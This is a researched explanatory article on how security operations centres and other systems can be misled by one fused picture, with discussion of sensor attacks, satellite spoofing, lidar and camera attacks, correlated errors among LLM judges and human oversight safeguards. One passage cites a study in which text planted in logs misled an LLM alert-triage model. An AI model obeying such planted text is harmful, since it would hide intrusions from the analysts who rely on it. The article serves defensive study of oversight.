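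An attacker can also make a sensor report an interval so wide that it is almost useless. If C reports 0–5,000 m, the result is 970–1,060 m, which is wider than either honest interval. Adding a fourth sensor that reports 980–1,040 m narrows the result to 980–1,040 m. Marzullo proves that if n is more than 3f, the result is never wider than the widest honest interval. This guarantee therefore requires at least four sensors if one is bad. If the system can recognise and reject intervals that are too wide, 2f + 1 sensors are enough, or three if one is bad.

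A similar limit applies to a system that estimates a whole state over time. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that a system can recover the true state despite any q corrupted sensors only if the state remains *observable* after any 2q sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings are enough to determine it.

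To withstand q corrupted sensors, a system must be able to distinguish between possible states even after any 2q sensors are removed. Suppose that without some set of 2q sensors, the rest can't distinguish the true state from a false one. An attacker can corrupt half of that set so that their readings fit the false state, while the other half's readings still fit the true one. The remaining sensors' readings fit both. Either state would explain the readings if exactly q sensors were wrong, so the system has no basis for choosing between them.

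This explains why the grid operator could tell that one of her three meters was wrong but not which one. She could correct one bad meter only if any single meter determined both flows, which is impossible. If she adds a fourth meter that measures the difference, x1 − x2, any two of the four determine both flows. If an attacker then changes the first reading to 13, the readings are 13, 5, 15 and 5. The last three are consistent with flows of 10 and 5, and no other three are consistent with any pair of flows, so the first meter must be wrong.

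With many sensors, checking every possible set of corrupted ones takes too long. If ten of 1,122 meters are corrupted, there are about 10²⁴ sets to check. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method, which in this case means choosing the state with the smallest total absolute difference between the readings it predicts and the actual readings. For the readings 13, 5, 15 and 5, the true flows of 10 and 5 give a total of 3, while flows of 13 and 5 give 6, so the method chooses the true flows. Least squares, the usual method, would give 11 and 5.

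The faster method can also fail where the full search would succeed. If the attacker raises the third reading to 18 instead, the readings are 10, 5, 18 and 5. The true flows differ from these readings by a total of 3, but so do flows of 11.5 and 6.5. The full search would pick the true flows, because they require only one meter to be wrong, while the alternative requires two.

Taking readings over time can help a system tolerate corrupted sensors. For example, two readings from a sensor that measures only a ship's position also give the ship's speed. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all systems can tolerate the maximum possible number of corrupted sensors this way, but that maximum is always less than half the total. A system with five sensors can tolerate at most two corrupted ones.

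These guarantees depend on assumptions that an attacker may be able to break. Fawzi and colleagues assume that the system follows known linear equations, that uncorrupted readings contain no noise and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. They defend the last assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor takes longer than calculating an estimate. Marzullo assumes that sensors fail independently and that somebody knows the largest number that could be wrong. If all four sensors at a site send their data through one gateway, an attacker who breaks into the gateway controls all four. Designers should therefore count how many sensors a single break-in could corrupt before relying on either result.

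### Interference with satellite navigation

Ships and aircraft face a similar problem when someone interferes with satellite navigation. *Jamming* drowns out the satellites' weak signals, so a receiver loses its position, while *spoofing* imitates them, so the receiver calculates a false position that may look normal.

One bad position from a ship's navigation receiver can reach several displays. The receiver supplies the electronic chart on the bridge and the position report that the ship broadcasts by radio. Other ships and the coastal command centre plot that report on their own screens. All these displays can agree on the wrong position because they depend on the same receiver. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate sources fail together.

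In March 2025 the United Nations agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly expressed "grave concern" about growing interference with satellite navigation signals. They urged governments to keep enough conventional navigation equipment to cope when those signals fail or are wrong.

Three months later, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, interference disrupted navigation on many ships in and around the Persian Gulf. On 17 June 2025 two tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided near the Strait of Hormuz. Reuters reported that tracking data had placed the Front Eagle on land in Iran two days earlier. The United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement on one of the ships, so while there is good evidence of the false positions, there isn't good evidence that they contributed to the collision.

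The map was enough to expose that error, since a tanker can't sail on land. A speed check can expose others. If a ship's reported position jumps 40 nautical miles in six minutes, it would have to be travelling at 400 knots. But neither check will catch a false position that stays at sea and changes at a believable speed. To catch one, the centre needs a feed that doesn't use satellite navigation, such as coastal radar. If the radar shows a ship five miles from its reported position, at least one of the feeds is wrong.

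Cross-checks can also cast doubt on a report of interference. The European Commission said that jamming had affected a flight carrying its president, Ursula von der Leyen, to Plovdiv, Bulgaria, on 31 August 2025, and that the Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia. Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, replied that the aircraft's transponder had reported good satellite signal quality from take-off to landing. Bulgaria's prime minister later told parliament that the flight's records didn't support the claim of jamming. The transponder's figure would be weak evidence against spoofing, which can deceive the aircraft's own equipment, but it is stronger evidence against jamming, which would normally lower the reported quality.

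### Tests on cameras and lidar

Experiments on self-driving vehicles provide more controlled evidence. Many of these vehicles combine cameras with *lidar*, a sensor that measures distance using laser pulses. Researchers have attacked one of these sensors while leaving the other alone, which tests whether accurate data from one can correct false data from the other.

Fusion helped against crude attacks in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first added false lidar data without trying to match the camera's view. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion systems in this test. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

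The results changed when the false lidar data were consistent with the camera image. All eight systems that Hallyburton and colleagues tested were vulnerable, including five that combined camera and lidar. For real vehicles between 15 and 40 m away, the attack could create a false object in nearly 100% of cases. At 35 m, it could also hide about half of the real vehicles from all but one of the systems in the main experiment. The cameras were working properly, but a single image contains little information about distance, so it didn't contradict the false data.

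These percentages are close to a best case for the attacker. A vehicle counted as vulnerable if at least one of many simulated variations succeeded, and an attacker on a road might not know which one to use. The researchers showed with real equipment that they could place false data consistently, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the attacker and the target moving.

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) instead attacked only the camera. They tested six fusion systems and, for comparison, one that used only cameras. Some attacks altered part of the background and were meant to hide everything nearby, while others were meant to hide one object. The table gives detection scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The scores cover all objects for background attacks and only the targeted object for the others.

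| Attack | System | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| Background | BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| Background | Four other fusion systems | 0.724 to 0.850 | Almost unchanged |
| One object | Six fusion systems, average | 0.728 | 0.156 |
| One object | Camera-only system | 0.955 | 0.095 |

Interference with the camera more than halved one system's overall score, even though the lidar data stayed accurate. Four others resisted the same kind of attack, so the result depends heavily on how a system combines its feeds. None of the six resisted an attack aimed at a single object. Fusion still helped a little, since the target's score fell by 79% on average, compared with 90% for the camera-only system.

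These targeted attacks hardly changed the scores for other objects in the scene, so a test that measures only average accuracy could miss an attack that hides one pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues also tried the attack with photographs of real pedestrians, whose average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. But they combined the new photographs with old lidar recordings of a similar scene, so this wasn't a complete test on a moving vehicle.

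More recent work on cameras and radar reached a similar conclusion. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou (2026) tested five fusion algorithms and found that moderate interference with the camera severely degraded them. Zhou concludes that fusion "does not inherently guarantee robustness" and recommends estimating how reliable each sensor is at any moment.

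These systems fail partly because of how they combine data. Many of them merge partly processed camera and lidar data inside one neural network, before either sensor has produced its own list of objects. This leaves no separate results to compare, such as a pedestrian detected by lidar but not by the camera. Keeping separate results would reveal such a conflict, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, since one of the eight systems that Hallyburton's team defeated processes each sensor's data separately before combining the results.

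### Flooding the analysts

An attacker can also defeat a SOC without falsifying anything, by triggering thousands of alerts that use up the analysts' time. Every sensor may be working properly and every alert may be accurate, because each one reports something the attacker really did, so the residual test would find nothing wrong.

Suppose a SOC's analysts can review 480 alerts in a shift and normally get 400. If an attacker adds 4,400, analysts who choose alerts at random have only a 10% chance of reviewing the one that reveals the break-in during that shift. If they work through the queue in order, they will need ten shifts to reach the last alert, even if no more arrive.

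If all 4,400 alerts in a flood come from one address and report the same thing, correlation can combine them into a single incident. A more varied flood will produce many incidents, and each needs a decision. Analysts under pressure may also silence the noisiest detection rule, which could be the one that would have caught the break-in.

Triage software doesn't get tired, so it can relieve the shortage of analysts' attention. At the false alarm rate that the LLM system AIDA achieved in a simulated company, only about 58 of the 4,800 alerts would reach the analysts. But an attacker can deliberately trigger alerts that are hard to dismiss, or try to mislead the software. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026), Pandey and Bhujang found that text planted in synthetic logs could mislead the one small language model they tested, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.

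## Which safeguards reduce dependence on one picture?

The best protection against a wrong picture is evidence that would not be wrong for the same reason. Such evidence is hard to get because separate sensors, programs and AI models often share faults that nobody notices until the systems fail together. A SOC also needs ways to see what its picture leaves out and to measure how often the picture is wrong.

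### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that had to validate such warnings. More reports followed, until the system showed five launches.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct the probable cause. The satellite was built to detect infrared light from hot exhaust gases. At that moment it was in line with the sun and a missile field in Montana, and high clouds may have reflected sunlight into its sensor.

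Petrov judged the alarm false. He reasoned that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any launch. Accounts differ on whether he prevented a nuclear war. His superiors could still have rejected the warning, and Soviet forces may have been under orders to wait for explosions before launching.

The five reports were much weaker evidence than they seemed because they came from one satellite and, if the reconstruction is right, had one cause. A second satellite at the same angle might well have given the same false alarm. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added one that viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so that reflections could not blind both at once. Radar is a stronger check because it detects objects by bouncing radio waves off them, so sunlight on clouds doesn't affect it.

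*Dual phenomenology* is the American rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes it as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike, with infrared satellites and radar as the main sources. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, describes a US Strategic Command instruction that also uses the rule to set the threat level of a possible missile launch.

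Requiring both satellites and radar to detect an attack delays the warning. Soviet radar could give leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30, so waiting for radar would have used up half the warning time. The requirement also makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each kind of sensor independently detects 95% of real launches, both will detect only about 90%.

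A fused picture can make the rule impossible to apply. If the screen shows only "missile, 97%", the operator can't tell whether two sensors detected the missile or only one did, with high confidence. Richter and Tom argue that Chinese research on fusing missile-warning data could weaken dual phenomenology in this way, although they rely on published papers and can't be certain what rules China's forces follow. A system can avoid the problem by displaying each sensor's result next to the combined one.

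In a SOC, the firewall can serve the same purpose as the radar, because an intruder who controls a laptop doesn't automatically control the firewall's logs. Two products that both analyse the laptop's own logs don't provide this protection, even if different companies make them.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have tried to create independence by having separate teams write the same program. In *N-version programming*, a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

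In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every program on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was correct on more than 99% of the tests.

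Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same subtle mistakes. Four, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not always true when a computer rounds its numbers. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so separating the teams had not made their failures independent.

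Each program produced 241 results per test, and the researchers recorded a failure if any of them was wrong. Two programs could therefore be counted as failing on the same test even if they failed in different ways, and a comparison would expose the disagreement. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. The researchers had originally concluded only that the method may still work but may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

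Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of the students. They used 23 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Joint failures were again far more common than expected, with 429 instead of about 115. These shared faults reduced the benefit of having several versions, but voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 of the million tests on average, while a group of three failed on 131.

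### What is a second AI opinion worth?

A SOC that doesn't fully trust one language model might use another to check its verdicts. The more often both models make the same mistake, the less useful this check is.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Shared training is only one possible reason, since a tempting wrong answer can also mislead people who answer independently.

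More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. On the same questions, the agreement rate was about 2 percentage points higher when two models had the same maker, and more than 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation above average in accuracy. A SOC that buys the two most accurate models from two different companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven makers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average statistical correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the same reasoning as the earlier formula for dependent sources, the number of independent votes in the panel is

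9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Some sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions, where models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The table compares majority votes with the best single model in both studies.

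| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first set of sentences | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set of sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the better explanation of a story | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |

These results are consistent with the success of voting among programs, because Ron and colleagues compared groups of three with the average program, not the best one. A SOC that knows which model is best on its alerts should probably use that one. If it doesn't know, voting keeps it from relying on a bad model alone.

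Forecasts seem to show even more dependence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the same formula, the three models would count as only about 1.2 independent ones. But this method exaggerates the dependence, because forecasters can have the same error without having made a mistake. If two excellent forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7.

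Researchers disagree about whether choosing models from different families reduces shared errors. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that model pairs with a common origin agreed on 42% of their errors and other pairs on 44%. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different family shared no fewer errors with the first model. Kim and colleagues, though, found that sharing a maker or a basic design had an effect of only 2 to 8 points, which a small study could easily miss.

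Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and found that errors had a correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model and 0.59 between different models. At those correlations, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to about 1.7. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that giving each run a different reasoning strategy did not solve this problem in competition mathematics.

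Suppose that two models triage alerts, each misses 5% of attacks, and the SOC escalates an alert if either model calls it an attack. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.25% of attacks. With a correlation of 0.39 between their misses, both would miss about 2.1%. The second model would still catch more than half of the attacks that the first misses, but both would miss about eight times as many as the SOC would expect if it assumed independence. The correlation could be higher or lower for security alerts, since Kohli's tests used ordinary sentences.

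A SOC can measure how often two models miss the same attacks by running both on past alerts with known outcomes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues that a model's value to a group depends on the new information it adds as well as its accuracy, so a slightly less accurate second model may be the better choice.

Adding a second, independent model doesn't help if both models read the same false record. If the inventory wrongly lists a server as fully updated, both can dismiss an attack on it. Giving the second model a different feed will often help more than choosing a different model for the same feed.

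### Showing gaps and disagreements

Some safety systems run two programs and stop if the results disagree, without having to work out which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control parts of its wings, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed by more than a set amount.

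This works on a railway because stopping the trains is usually safe. A SOC has no equally safe way to stop, since disconnecting every machine whose feeds disagree would halt the company's work. It can at least avoid automatically closing alerts when the feeds disagree, and show the analyst the conflict, for example that login records point to an intruder while the laptop's monitoring software reports nothing.

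The screen should also distinguish a feed that reports nothing suspicious from one that has stopped reporting. Total volume is a poor guide, as the loss of Microsoft's logs showed. It is better to have each source send a test record every minute. If a fault destroys 5% of all records, about 72 of the day's 1,440 test records will be missing, which is easy to notice even when ordinary traffic rises and falls by 10%. The test records must start at the source and travel the same route as the real ones, or they will not reveal faults along the way.

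Each statement in an incident summary should link to the search that produced it and to the original record, with the time the record arrived. This data lineage lets an analyst check the statement quickly and notice double counting, such as when four apparently separate findings all link to one entry in a threat list.

Little direct evidence shows how much these displays help in a SOC. The maze experiments described earlier suggest that people use evidence when it is quick to check, and the only lasting remedy Liu and Gao found for misled models was to show them which claims the code contradicted. But analysts could start to ignore a screen with twenty warnings about minor gaps. A SOC should therefore show a gap prominently only when it could change the verdict on the alert.

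### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing* measure makes people think about a problem before they can accept a machine's answer. In one version, they commit to a judgement, then see the AI's answer and can change their own.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such forcing measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Volunteers chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who generally enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. In a SOC, the analysts who most need these measures may therefore gain least from them and look for ways around them.

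Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people defend their own mistakes. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, so they did not necessarily become more accurate. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

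Having analysts commit to a judgment before they see the AI's verdict also removes most of the time saved. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to investigate an alert without the AI and two minutes to read the AI's verdict, each review takes 22 minutes instead of two, because she has to do both. A SOC could require this only for alerts that might lead to a serious action and for a small random sample of the rest. If the analyst and the AI disagree on one of these alerts, it should go to a second analyst who hasn't yet judged it.

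### Checking closed alerts

Analysts can't correct a dismissal they never see, so someone should check a random sample of the alerts the system has closed. The reviewer should work from the original records without seeing the system's explanation, since she may otherwise accept it for the same reasons anyone else would.

Suppose the system closes 10,000 alerts, and analysts check 300 of them and find no missed attacks. The SOC can then be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the closed alerts, or 100, were missed attacks.

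That may be far too many. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 alerts came from attacks and the system closed all ten. It would have missed every attack, yet a sample of 300 would contain none of them 74% of the time. If the system had missed only one attack, the analysts would have to check 9,500 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Analysts can do better by concentrating on doubtful cases. Suppose the system closed 500 of the alerts after searches that returned nothing, and eight of the ten missed attacks are among those. If analysts check 250 of the 500, they have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missed attack. They can spend the other 50 checks on the remaining 9,500 alerts, in case their idea of what is doubtful is wrong. When they estimate the overall miss rate, they must weight the two groups by size, because doubtful alerts are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

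Spending five minutes on each alert instead of half an hour would cut the time for 300 checks from 150 hours to 25, but a reviewer working that quickly may miss the same things the system does.

### Planting test attacks

A SOC can also find misses by staging attacks and checking whether they are detected. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way. Software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the machine records whether the screener notices it.

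A SOC can ask a trusted team to carry out a harmless version of a real attack on one of its own laptops. The team then checks whether the laptop recorded the activity, the record reached the SIEM, a rule raised an alert, and the AI escalated it. The test can reveal missing logs, which reviewing a sample of closed alerts can't, because an attack that leaves no record never becomes an alert.

A random sample of closed alerts estimates how many of them were attacks, whereas planted tests estimate what share of attacks the system misses. Suppose the team plants 60 attacks and the system catches 57. The estimated miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. If real attacks are rare, even this imprecise estimate is far more informative than 300 random checks.

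However, the estimate applies only to attacks like the planted ones. AIDA, the LLM system that caught nearly every attack in a simulated company, missed four of the five that weren't the usual web scans. If every test is a website scan on a Monday morning, a system may do very well and still miss someone using a stolen password on a Friday night. The team should vary the methods, machines and times of the planted attacks, and include some in which one feed is missing or false.

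Tests may also improve people's attention, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Frequent planted attacks could therefore keep analysts more alert, but the measured detection rate would then be higher than in an ordinary week without tests.

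One person on duty has to know about each test, so that nobody shuts down the payroll system in response. The SOC also has to keep its analysts from assuming that an odd alert is probably just the test.

### Matching authority to consequence

A SOC can't apply every safeguard to every alert, but it can let software act on its own when the action would cause little disruption and is easy to undo, and require independent confirmation for all other actions.

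| Action | Who can authorise it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Add information to an alert | Software | None beyond the alert |
| Disconnect one office laptop for an hour | Software, which notifies an analyst | One strong alert |
| Disable an administrator's account | Analyst | A second feed that the intruder is unlikely to control |
| Shut down the payroll server | Senior analyst and the server's owner | Two different kinds of evidence, checked in the original records |
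| Erase a machine | Senior analyst | The same, and a copy of the disk for investigators |

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more formal version, with five levels of autonomy from manual to fully automatic. The level depends on how complex and risky the task is and how much trust the system has earned. The paper illustrates the scheme with a language-model assistant in a simulated SOC, which shows that it is workable but not that it prevents mistakes in a real SOC.

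Confirming an alert takes time, and an intruder can do damage while the SOC waits. Suppose the check takes 20 minutes, during which a real intruder would cause $50,000 of additional damage. Disconnecting a laptop by mistake costs $100 in lost work, and shutting down the payroll server by mistake on payday costs $200,000. If the check always gives the right answer, the expected losses are as follows.

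| Chance that the attack is real | Wait for confirmation | Disconnect the laptop now | Shut down the server now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $4,000 | $92 | $184,000 |
| 80% | $40,000 | $20 | $40,000 |
| 95% | $47,500 | $5 | $10,000 |

The SOC should disconnect the laptop at once in all three cases. It should wait before shutting down the server if the chance is 8%, but shut it down immediately if the chance is 95%. So the objection is right for some alerts, and always requiring confirmation would cause harm. But the calculation depends on the stated probability being right, and an attacker who can corrupt the picture may be able to raise it. For actions that could kill people or start a war, an organisation has much stronger reasons to insist on a second kind of evidence, even when the first looks almost certain.

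A minor, reversible action, such as disconnecting a laptop, can also become serious when software repeats it. Disconnecting 2,000 laptops stops the company's work, and an attacker might trigger false alerts to cause this. Software should therefore need a person's approval to continue after, say, five disconnections in an hour.

Closing an alert is easy to overlook in such a scheme because it changes nothing on the network. In theory anyone can reopen the alert, but nobody will unless they know that closing it was a mistake. A SOC should treat dismissals as consequential decisions, keep the evidence, and have the software reopen the alerts automatically when new information arrives, such as a report that an address that had looked harmless belongs to criminals.

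Sending every uncertain case to a person isn't a solution either. Security Management's *How to Use AI Responsibly to Prevent SOC Analyst Burnout*, by a product manager at Motorola Solutions, acknowledges that this can bring back the flood of low-quality alerts that the AI was supposed to remove. If a system marks 10% of 24,000 daily alerts as uncertain, analysts will need 25 eight-hour shifts a day to review them at five minutes each.

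People also need to be able to work without the system when it is down or suspect. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, recommend that military commands keep a fallback that doesn't rely on digital systems, record the reasoning behind decisions and train officers to challenge it. They report no test of these measures. A SOC could test its own fallback by switching off the AI for a shift and measuring how many planted attacks the analysts catch.

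### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (which the Act calls "automation bias"), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They can't do this if the system gives them a verdict without access to the evidence behind it.

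These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July delayed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Many systems in this field will remain outside Article 14 even then. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a naval combat system or a military targeting platform. It lists safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but under its preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. Article 14 therefore probably won't apply to an ordinary SOC's triage agent either, although the SOC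 can adopt the same standard voluntarily.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is closer to independent confirmation, but both people may look at the same blurred photograph, because the Act does not require them to use different kinds of evidence.

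Official guidance for SOCs is more practical but not binding. In May 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and international partners published advice on SIEM systems and on SOAR, the software that responds to alerts automatically. They advise organisations to decide carefully which logs to collect, learn what normal activity looks like on their network, and keep testing whether the system detects attacks. They also warn that automated responses must not interfere with legitimate activity or human responders. An organisation that follows this advice will already be doing some of the feed checks and planted tests.

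American defence policy concentrates on weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't specify how much checking is appropriate. It also doesn't cover cyber capabilities or a chatbot that helps to write an intelligence report, even if the report leads to the use of force.

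In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires finished analysis to describe the quality and credibility of its sources, and Directive 206 requires it to cite them. An analyst who followed both would have to disclose that a claim about a ship's cargo came from a chatbot's reading of a manifest. But both directives predate the spread of language models, and it is unclear whether they covered the report on the Chinese ship, which may not have counted as finished analysis. CNN's sources said that no single set of guidelines governs how analysts use AI, so the amount of checking may depend on which office an analyst works in.
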